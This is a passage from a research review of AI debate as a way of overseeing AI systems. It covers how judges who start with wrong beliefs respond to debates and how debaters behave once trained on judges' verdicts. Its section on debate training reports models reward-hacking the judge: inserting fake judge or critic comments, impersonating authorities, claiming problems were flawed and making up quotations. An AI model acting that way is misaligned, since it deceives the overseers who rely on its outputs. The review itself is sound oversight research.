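A confident judge also has less reason to keep listening. Michael and colleagues deducted 0.05 points from the judge's score for each additional round. A judge at 50% who stops at once expects to score −1, so learning the answer for certain would add 1 point. For a judge who is 95% sure, it would seem to add only about 0.29 points, and for one who is 99% sure, about 0.08. Two more rounds would subtract 0.10 points, so the scoring gives the judge who is 99% sure a reason to end the debate before then, even if the honest debater needs both rounds to explain the proof.

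## Debate experiments with judges who start from a wrong belief

Two experiments have tested debate with judges who already had an opinion, often a wrong one. Carro and colleagues used scientific topics that few people know much about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19. Recchia and colleagues ran two related experiments in which people's wrong beliefs came partly from an AI system's answer.

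### Debates about little-known discoveries

Carro and colleagues chose ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each, they wrote a true and a false general belief, for example that people have, or have not, built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They also wrote ten pairs of more specific statements per topic. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable.

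The judges were people recruited online, and each took part in one debate or one consultancy. They first chose between the two general beliefs. Carro and colleagues call those who chose the true belief grounded judges and those who chose the false one erroneous judges. The judges then chose between two specific statements, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate about those statements and chose again.

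Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. They did not know what the judge believed. Each had to argue from the general belief that went with its side, so the dishonest debater in the aircraft example had to claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic plane. The same model acted as the adviser in consultancies.

| Protocol | Judges | Number | Right before | Right after |
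|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Grounded | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Erroneous | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Grounded | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Erroneous | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall gain from debate was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). The changes within each group were not, including the 24-point gain among erroneous judges (p = 0.16). So the evidence that debate helped the judges overall is stronger than the evidence that it helped the erroneous ones.

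Erroneous judges also scored below chance (50%) in every protocol Carro and colleagues tried, with a best result of 48%. Debaters who could identify these judges would therefore still have an incentive to lie, even though debate more than doubled the judges' accuracy.

### How much of the gain came from the debate

Only 20% of the 45 erroneous judges in the debate group chose the right specific statement at first, compared with between 30% and 37.5% of those in the study's four other groups. Some of the 45 had probably guessed and been unlucky, and would have done better on a second try whatever they read in between, an effect called regression to the mean. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without reading anything, so we don't know how large this effect was.

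Two of the other groups read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it. Including them brings the number of erroneous judges to 143, of whom 40 (28%) were right before the debate and 63 (44%) were right after it. The gain is 16 points instead of 24, but the sample is three times as large. Of these judges, 34 switched from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. If switches in both directions were equally likely, an imbalance that large would occur about once in a thousand tries. This calculation suggests that the gain was real, though it is less trustworthy than a planned test because the groups were pooled after the results were known.

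Grounded judges improved too, from 65% to 70% in the same three groups. This suggests that erroneous judges didn't improve just because the debates confused people into answering more or less at random. Random answers would pull both kinds of judges toward 50%, raising the accuracy of erroneous judges but lowering that of grounded judges.

Erroneous judges gained more mainly because more of them started with the wrong answer. Of the judges who first chose the wrong specific statement, debate corrected 34 of the 103 erroneous judges (33%) and 24 of the 64 grounded judges (38%). The false general belief made people much more likely to start with the wrong answer, but it seems to have made them hardly any harder to correct. It may also have made them more likely to abandon a right answer, since 28% of the erroneous judges who started with the right statement gave it up, compared with 12% of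 the grounded judges who did.

These beliefs were weak, however. Judges in the debate group who started from a wrong belief rated their initial confidence at 61 out of 100 on average. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics partly because familiarity affects confirmation bias, and they expected debate to work better where prior beliefs are weaker. Many judges also held a general belief without applying it to specific choices. Across the human experiments, judges' general and specific choices matched only 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no connection.

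The judges also couldn't check what the debaters told them, because the instructions forbade them to look anything up. If an honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic jet, entered commercial service in 1976, the opponent would deny that reliable supersonic flight existed, and the judges would have to decide which debater to believe. In the Monty Hall debate, the judge can work through the proof without trusting anyone. Experts might therefore do better with a proof than these judges did with contested facts, or they might do worse because they are far more confident.

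To test whether debate changes the general belief or only the answer to the question debated, one group of judges read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about another pair on the same topic. After the debate on American aviation policy, for example, they might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Erroneous judges were right 31% of the time on the question they answered before the debate and 48% of the time on the new one. Final scores were similar whether or not the question changed, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the benefit carried over. But the 58% overall accuracy on the new questions was not significantly better than guessing.

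### Juries of three

Carro and colleagues also examined whether several judges do better than one. After collecting individual verdicts, they grouped those from people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three, so the jurors never met. They determined a jury's answer either by majority vote or by weighting each vote in proportion to the juror's stated confidence.

| Majority of the jury | Majority vote, before and after | Confidence-weighted vote, before and after |
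|---|---|---|
| Grounded (36 juries) | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| Erroneous (36 juries) | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

Both overall gains were significant. The weighted vote had the highest accuracy of any protocol with human judges, but its advantage over a simple majority came from only two juries. Juries with an erroneous majority did no better than the single erroneous judges in the debate group, who were right 44.4% of the time.

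Simple probability explains why. Suppose each of three jurors is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each judge is right 70% of the time, about the figure for grounded judges after a debate, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time. If each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right only 41% of the time. Voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges share, and adding judges amplifies it further. With nine judges instead of three, the 41% would fall to 36%. When most of a profession has the same misconception, a panel can therefore do slightly worse than a single judge.

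Discussion made judges more confident without clearly improving their accuracy. In one group, 127 people read a debate, gave a verdict and then discussed it in online chats of two to four people for three to ten minutes. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part without favoring a side. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among the erroneous judges, 48% were right before the discussion and 48% after it, but their confidence also rose by about five points. In another group, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance, and confidence again rose by five points.

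It therefore makes sense to collect votes before jurors talk to each other, especially when votes are weighted by confidence. Straight after a debate, judges who gave a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole pool. But that pool mixed grounded and erroneous judges. Experts who share a mistake are likely to be confident about it, and weighting by confidence would then give the mistake more influence.

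### Mainstream and skeptical views of COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with stronger opinions, so they surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 with skeptical views on COVID-19 topics such as vaccines and masks. These judges decided whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The correct answers came from a collection of claims that experts had checked against scientific papers.

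In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over a claim for three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judge could question either of them. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o was also the adviser in the consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
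| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate's lead was statistically significant overall and among mainstream judges (p < 0.01), but not among skeptics (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges benefited most, but their test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's views was inconclusive (p = 0.13). Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The groups differed mainly in how they responded to a single consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate.

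The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judges of claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. The second study in both versions used only AI models as judges.

A skeptic in this experiment was not necessarily a judge with a wrong prior. Before any argument, skeptics were right about 62.0% of the claims in the debate sessions, almost as many as mainstream judges. Someone can distrust vaccines and still know that surgical masks work better than cloth ones. A closer match to the mistaken expert is a judge of either persuasion who had the particular claim wrong and was confident about it. Rahman and colleagues grouped the judges' answers by initial confidence:

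| Initial confidence | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| 40% to 70% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Above 70% | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

Debate corrected fewer wrong answers when judges were more confident. Among the most confident group, judges who were at least 70% sure, debate corrected a third of wrong answers. Consultancy corrected somewhat more, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.29). Judges who were 95% sure may have been even harder to persuade than the group as a whole.

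Debate did make judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Judges were overconfident after both, most of all when they said they were more than 80% sure.

### Correcting wrong answers and protecting right ones

Debate did better than consultancy overall in both experiments, but the published figures show that its advantage came from judges who started with the correct belief.

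| Study | Change during the session | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Wrong to right | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Right to wrong | 43 of 283 (15%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy did in either study, but it was much better at stopping people from abandoning right ones. That helps protect an overseer from persuasive lies, but it is a different benefit from correcting a judge who starts out wrong.

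Rahman and colleagues' study also found that initially wrong judges were less likely to correct themselves when the honest side had an opponent. In consultancy sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, 75% of these judges switched to the correct answer, compared with 45% in debates. But consultants arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51% of initially right judges to abandon their answers.

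As a rough comparison, suppose a consultant argues for the truth 90% of the time and judges respond as they did in this experiment. The consultant would correct about 69% of the judges who started out wrong and mislead about 14% of those who started out right. Debate corrected 45% and misled 15%, so the consultant would do better with judges who started out wrong and about as well with the rest.

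However, the comparison assumes that the adviser stays honest, and training it on judges' verdicts could make it dishonest. Nobody trained the debaters or consultants on the verdicts in these experiments.

### Judges who know the AI system's answer

Recchia and colleagues studied a different source of wrong priors. Their evaluators knew that an AI system was right most of the time, and could find out which answer it favored. Real overseers may often be in this position, such as when someone checking a powerful model's claim to be safe already expects the model to be right because it usually is. An evaluator's guess about the model's answer can sway them even if the model has not argued for it, which Recchia and colleagues call an implicit consultancy effect.

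In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. Each person's four questions included exactly three that the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Before the chat, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounted to a one-round debate.

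People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the chat, below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and reading the arguments had no significant effect on how much people's accuracy improved. But on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were right significantly more often than the others. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

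Reading both sides seems to have worked by making people defer less to the model. During the chat, people who had not read the arguments multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about five on average, and those who had read them by about three. Because the model was usually right, deferring less made their probabilities less accurate overall. People who had read both arguments had a Brier score of 0.376, against 0.329 for those who had not (lower is better).

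Each person got one question that the model had answered wrong, and people answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, people noticed contradictions in the model's replies, worked out the answer from information in them, or both. People would detect a wrong answer less often if the model defended it consistently.

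The second experiment gave people far more time and let them check the model's claims. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, then researched the topic online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

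The lists did not help. Participants who had the lists were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time. Experts who reviewed the lists thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The same was true of a later batch who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, suggesting that people grew more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it. A long explanation that ends in a mistake can contain many true statements, so someone who checks them one by one will mostly find confirmation.

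Another possible explanation for the result is that GPT-4 got these questions wrong because the available sources are misleading, and the same sources could have misled people with no bias. Ten additional people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time, the same as the 106 people who had seen them. Two of the ten, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106, while two others did very badly. This hints that some researchers do better without seeing GPT-4's answers, but ten people are too few to establish it. A better test would show some people the right answer and others the wrong answer to the same question before they did the same research.

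Recchia and colleagues caution that their disappointing results concern only these simple protocols and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Neither experiment included a multi-round debate.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging experiment from 2022. In that experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that questioning the model closely had helped. But when Recchia and colleagues analyzed the transcripts, people who answered factual questions correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than people who answered incorrectly (5.6). People did best when they didn't consult the model at all. On questions about long stories, the number of messages made no significant difference.

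Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This is hard to establish from transcripts, because people also send more messages about harder questions. If Recchia and colleagues are right, the method worked because people and the model knew different things, and it would help little once the model knew nearly everything the people did.

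The same rule has a more immediate flaw for confident experts, because an expert who consults the AI system only when unsure will never consult it about a mistaken belief they hold confidently. Debate at least shows them the opposing argument.

### The missing experiment with expert judges

All of these judges were laypeople or were judging questions outside any field they knew well. Carro and colleagues' judges held weak beliefs about unfamiliar topics. Some of Rahman and colleagues' judges were confident about COVID-19, but that is different from having studied virology. A search found no debate experiments in which human experts judged questions in their own field.

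Some related projects don't include such judges. In *BLUEmed* (2026), a system for finding errors in clinical notes, two AI experts argue over a note, and the judge is another AI model rather than a clinician. Its designers show the judge only the arguments and the medical references, not the note, to reduce the chance that it forms its own opinion first. An early opinion would be harder to prevent in a human expert, who may recognize the question as soon as the debaters start discussing it. In *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, non-programmers judged code as stand-ins for human experts.

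To fill the gap, researchers would need questions that experts confidently get wrong but that a computer or a formal proof can settle. They could write some by changing a familiar problem. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, switching doors gives a 2/3 chance of winning. If the host instead opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the chance would be only 1/2, but some statisticians would probably still answer 2/3 from memory. Programmers could judge functions like the misleading one in the first NYU pilot.

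The experts would first answer each question and give a probability. When an expert was at least 90% sure of a wrong answer, the researchers would assign one of four conditions at random:

1. The expert answers again later without reading anything new.
2. The expert reads only the correct argument.
3. The expert judges a debate between AI systems defending the right answer and the expert's own.
4. The expert questions a consultant.

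The condition with no new reading would show how many experts correct themselves anyway, which Carro and colleagues could not measure. Comparing the correct argument alone with the debate would show how much an opponent helps a mistaken expert hold on to the wrong answer. Experts who were at least 90% sure of a right answer would go through matching conditions, with a flawed argument of similar length against their answer. Without this comparison, a protocol could look successful only because it made experts doubt their answers, whether right or wrong.

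The researchers could test whether answering first makes experts stubborn by having some experts judge debates without answering beforehand, on questions that most of their colleagues had confidently got wrong.

The experiment would mainly measure how often confident, mistaken experts choose the right answer after a debate. Any improvement over the other conditions would be useful, but the rate would have to exceed 50% for honesty to be the better strategy for a debater. In the experiments with laypeople, the rate was about a third among Rahman and colleagues' most confident judges.

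The experiment would be large but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 35% rate in one condition and 50% in another, the researchers would need about 170 verdicts per condition, or 680 across all four. If experts were confidently wrong on a fifth of the questions, that would take about 3,400 initial answers, which 170 experts could provide by answering 20 questions each. In practice, the researchers would need somewhat more answers, because verdicts from the same expert tend to be similar.

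## AI models as judges, and what training by debate adds

Training a model by debate takes more verdicts than human experts could easily supply. In their study of debate training, Kenton and colleagues used a weaker AI model as the judge. They think developers may naturally use each generation of models to judge the next. Training on a model's verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

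A model judge can inherit the experts' mistakes. If developers train it to predict expert verdicts, and the experts reject the correct answer to the Monty Hall puzzle, the model must reject it too to predict them well. Even without that training, it learns from textbooks and articles the same experts wrote. Having the same model vote several times would not remove such a mistake.

### Debates before model judges with a false belief

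Carro and colleagues held debates on their ten scientific topics before AI judges as well as people. The instructions gave each AI judge a true or a false general belief, such as that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each model judged 198 debates with each kind of belief, and was right this often:

| Judge | True belief, before and after debate | False belief, before and after debate |
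|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Claude's decline with a false belief could be due to chance (p = 0.13), but GPT-5.2's decline and Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement almost certainly were not (p < 0.001 for both). GPT-5.2 started with the right answer in 33 of its 198 false-belief debates and abandoned it in 28 of them, and it corrected only 6 of its 165 wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 40 of its 191 wrong answers. Among people who held the false general belief, debate corrected about a third of wrong answers.

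All five models still chose the wrong answer in at least 73% of these debates, so debaters trained to persuade any of them would learn to defend the false belief.

Consultancy raised accuracy from 11% to 21% among Claude judges with a false belief. But it lowered accuracy from 92% to 75% among those with a true belief, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time and Claude often agreed. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) starts from a similar contrast, that models readily give in when a user argues back but perform well when they see the conflicting arguments side by side. The human experiments showed a milder form of the same trade-off. Debate mainly protected right answers and corrected no more wrong ones than consultancy did.

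Adding more copies of Claude hardly helped. When two of three judges had the false belief, a majority vote was right 12.1% of the time both before and after the debate. When four of seven had it, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 20.7%. Making three judges discuss the debate until they agreed lowered overall accuracy from 49% to 44%. But in panels of seven that mixed different models, discussion raised members' accuracy from 58% to 64%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from the mixture of models.

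### Whether a prompted belief is a real one

Carro and colleagues had to supply the false beliefs because the models already answered most of the questions correctly. Without an assigned belief, Claude was right 85% of the time before any debate. Debate then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but produced no significant gain for the other four models.

Carro and colleagues instructed judges with an assigned belief to respond "authentically from this perspective" and not to rely on general knowledge when giving a verdict, but allowed them to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the false belief may therefore have just been playing its assigned role. The researchers acknowledge that some of their results may reflect how models balance conflicting instructions rather than how they revise beliefs.

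Assigned beliefs still affected judges' confidence as well as their final choices. In the panels, judges reported 4 to 13 points more confidence in answers that matched their assigned belief than in answers that did not. Judges with a false belief were therefore less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Even so, weighting votes by confidence did not lower the panels' overall accuracy. In panels of seven where four judges had the false belief, the weighted vote was right 42.9% of the time after the debate, against 20.7% for a simple majority, probably because a confident minority could outweigh the rest. The weighted vote was already right 44.4% of the time before the debate, so debate did not produce this advantage. Where four of the seven had the true belief, weighting lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 81.3%.

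Carro and colleagues also tried pushing the internal activity of three small open models toward patterns associated with characters such as a science skeptic who is afraid of flying. On its own, this made the models' initial answers match the intended belief 58% of the time, compared with 76% for written instructions. Debate did not significantly improve accuracy with either method.

These small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B judged 83% of debates correctly when the honest side went first and 42% when it went second. Because order had such a large effect, its verdicts are weak evidence about whether a good argument can overcome a belief.

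### Beliefs that models acquire in training

A belief that a model learns in training is more like an expert's. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive arguments were from 1 to 7. In one example, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence offers evidence, and human raters gave both a 1.

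The researchers then examined the models' written reasoning where they had given a bare claim a high score. In 88% of these cases, the model wrote that the claim lacked evidence but rated it highly anyway, often because it was generally accepted as true. None of the four versions of the instructions solved the problem, including one that told models to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed.

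Zahraei and colleagues found the same bias when models scored debates in which both sides' speeches had the same structure. On harmful claims, GPT-4o mini rated the true side about two points higher. Asking for explicit reasoning sometimes increased the bias. For one small model, OLMo-3-7B, the true side's lead grew from 0.36 to 2.86 points. Developers who read a judge's reasoning to check its fairness could therefore find a sensible list of weaknesses followed by a biased score.

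Favoring true claims is a mistake when rating rhetoric, but a debate judge is supposed to find the truth and may use what it knows. To separate the effect of belief from the effect of truth, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, and trained a model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its rating of the unsupported claim that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6, while its rating of a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. Anvik does not exist, so the ratings changed because of what the model believed, not because it had learned anything true about him.

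A model's beliefs can also interfere with a check that needs no judgment. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to mark answers using an answer key, then replaced the correct entries in the key with wrong ones. If the right answer to a question was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, for instance, the key might name Jens Lehmann. The models only had to check whether an answer matched the key, much as the students in the syllogism experiments only had to check the logic.

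GPT-4o's accuracy at grading answers to science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, when entries in the answer key were randomly replaced. It and the other models tested mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the key. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what a model already believed, so the models could do the task, but their beliefs interfered. Telling them to reason step by step did not fix this, and larger models were not consistently better.

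GPT-5, however, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell from 98.6% to 49.3%. Better models may therefore be able to keep their beliefs about a conclusion from affecting a check. But these keys were wrong and the models' beliefs were right, so the test shows whether a judge can set aside a correct belief when told to, not whether it would give up a false one.

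Letting a judge gather its own evidence may not remove the problem either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges each confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database. One of them had received a false warning from a supposed expert beforehand, and it still judged the program a failure.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Most studies of model judges have tested whether debate helps a weaker model supervise a stronger one, without giving the judge a false belief. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, code and logic. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, but debate had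 little or no advantage when the judge and debaters had the same information.

The 2024 study also let the AI choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally likely to convince the judge whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Kenton and colleagues suggested that models might judge debates poorly because their training mostly teaches them to answer questions directly.

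Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions where debate does help even though nothing is hidden from the judge. In their version, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic assessed it and was free to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

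Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five model pairings, and had no clear effect in the other two. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as evidence rather than as a claim to test. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of the models' general ability.

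Where debate worked, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. It leaned toward rejecting solutions before it read any speeches, and the largest change in its verdicts was toward accepting correct ones. This case is more relevant to stubborn experts, although a general tendency to reject is easier to overcome than a firm belief that a particular answer is false. The result still shows that debate can help judges accept correct solutions as well as reject wrong ones.

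An honest AI system that is right where an expert is wrong meets the first of these conditions by definition. The harder condition to meet is that the expert checks its argument instead of dismissing it because of the conclusion. Before using a panel of experts, a developer could measure this by planting errors in short arguments and seeing whether the experts' objections point to the steps that contain them.

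### What happens when debaters train on the verdicts

None of those studies trained the debaters. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to critique the solutions. They based the rewards on a judge's verdicts and used the correct answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained another model on the same judge's verdicts without a critic.

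When the model was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising even after its accuracy began to fall. It had learned to earn a high score without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic, wrote in an authoritative tone and claimed that problems were flawed. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating someone in about 90% of its solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

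With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and the model's accuracy did not collapse. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, on questions where nobody knows the answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

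Participants trained by debate were still dishonest in some ways. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but they stopped doing so because they were rewarded only for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Adding a rebuttal from the solver improved the weakened judge's verdicts, though the solver also resorted to writing in capital letters and making accusations.

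In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues came closer to testing whether a debater can learn to overturn a judge's mistake. They rewarded a critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, and the critic improved only slowly. A second critic, rewarded for classifying the solutions itself, learned to do so accurately. The model learned which solutions were right much more easily than it learned to convince the judge.

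The researchers suggest that the judge may have been stubborn or its feedback too noisy. Its repeated votes on the same exchange could help distinguish the two, since a stubborn judge would give the same wrong verdict nearly every time, while a noisy one would split its votes. Only the stubborn judge resembles an expert with a wrong prior, and Kenton and colleagues did not measure which answer their judge favored before it read the arguments.

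### What a word limit does to the honest side

At first, the critic had no word limit. Its criticisms grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues now expect debaters to hack the judge unless something restricts them. Limiting criticisms and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The solver's accuracy still held up at that length.

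The word limits also kept critics from fully explaining subtle errors. This problem is probably worse when the judge starts out confident in the wrong answer. The three-sentence proof of the Monty Hall answer takes about 50 words, so it just fits the tightest limit. Working through a case where the host opens a particular door takes about 90 more. An honest critic who also wanted to explain why 1/2 seems right, or describe the version with a million doors, would need more than 150 words. A solver who defends 1/2 needs only a sentence to remind the judge that two doors are closed.

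Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a word limit hurts the honest side. Three independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 3 each should raise a judge's confidence in the honest side's answer from 5% to 59%, but two should raise it only to 32%. If each argument takes 50 words, the honest side can win under a 150-word limit but not under a 100-word one. The shorter limit also restricts the dishonest side, but that side does not need to change the judge's mind.

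A word limit would do less harm if the honest debater could use its words where they matter most. In Kenton and colleagues' format, the judge speaks only at the end, so the critic has to guess which step the judge will doubt. If the judge named that step first, the critic could use all its words on it. More rounds could also help, but the evidence is mixed. Elasky and colleagues found that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference, and Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn helped only their weakened judge.

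A critic in the 2026 study could exceed the length limit, but it lost reward in proportion to the excess. A longer explanation could still increase its total reward if it changed enough votes. However, a debater has to discover this during training, and until its longer explanations start to persuade the judge, the penalty trains it to shorten them.

None of these experiments varied the word limit for judges known to hold a wrong belief. Carro and colleagues kept a 100-word limit throughout. A useful test would give mistaken judges the same proof explained at different lengths, and give judges who start out right a flawed argument at each of those lengths. Longer explanations would be worth allowing only if they helped the proof more than they helped the flawed argument.

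### What model judges can show about human experts

Arguments often influence models and people in similar ways. Palta, Rankel and colleagues, in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 human and 13,600 AI judgments of how plausible answers to everyday questions were. People rated an answer as more plausible after reading AI-written arguments for it and less plausible after reading arguments against it, and the AI judges showed similar patterns. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with different political views. The assigned views strongly affected how severe their verdicts were, and emotional pleas could backfire, as studies of human juries had also found.

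Researchers can't use similar patterns to predict how often an expert will reject a proof. Carro and colleagues used the same topics and debaters for human and AI judges, yet people with a false belief tended to improve while GPT-5.2 got worse. Results also differed among the five models, so a researcher who had tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro would have reached a much more hopeful conclusion than one who had tested only GPT-5.2.

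Models also differ from experts in ways that better prompts would not fix. A model told to believe something false may still have the correct answer in its training data, while a mistaken expert may never have seen it. For well-known misconceptions, such as those about the Monty Hall problem, the training data probably contains the correct solution many times, so the model will not start out wrong. Unlike an expert, a model has no reputation to protect and has not spent years teaching students the wrong answer.

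Results from model judges apply most directly to model judges, which matters because developers may use such judges to train other models. Model judges also allow an experiment that nobody could run on people. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that teach a false result in some field, as Zahraei and colleagues taught a model about Dr. Anvik, and train another copy on documents that omit the result. Both copies would then judge a valid proof that the result is false, and a version of the proof with one faulty step. Any difference in how often they rejected the valid proof would come from the belief, because the copies would otherwise be nearly identical. Researchers could use this setup to compare word limits, extra rounds and instructions to name the faulty step, and save the experts' time for the protocols that worked best.

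## Whether debate's theoretical guarantees survive a systematically wrong judge

Experiments show how often particular judges go wrong, but theorists have tried to prove more generally that debate leads to correct answers whenever the debaters play well and the judge meets certain conditions. Such a proof would be most useful on questions whose answers nobody can check. Most of the proofs assume that the judge answers small questions correctly, which an expert with a wrong belief may not do.

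### A long computation that consults a person

In these proofs, debate is a shortcut for a much longer process of reasoning, which theorists call M. M breaks a large question into smaller ones until it reaches leaf questions, which a person answers directly, and then combines the answers by fixed rules. Theorists call this person the human oracle, or H, because M uses the answers without checking how the person reached them.

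For example, M might work out whether a drug shortens colds by asking H ten questions about each of 400 trials, such as whether the researchers assigned patients at random. It would discard the trials that failed these checks and average the results of the rest. That takes 4,000 human judgments, far too many to repeat for every question in training.

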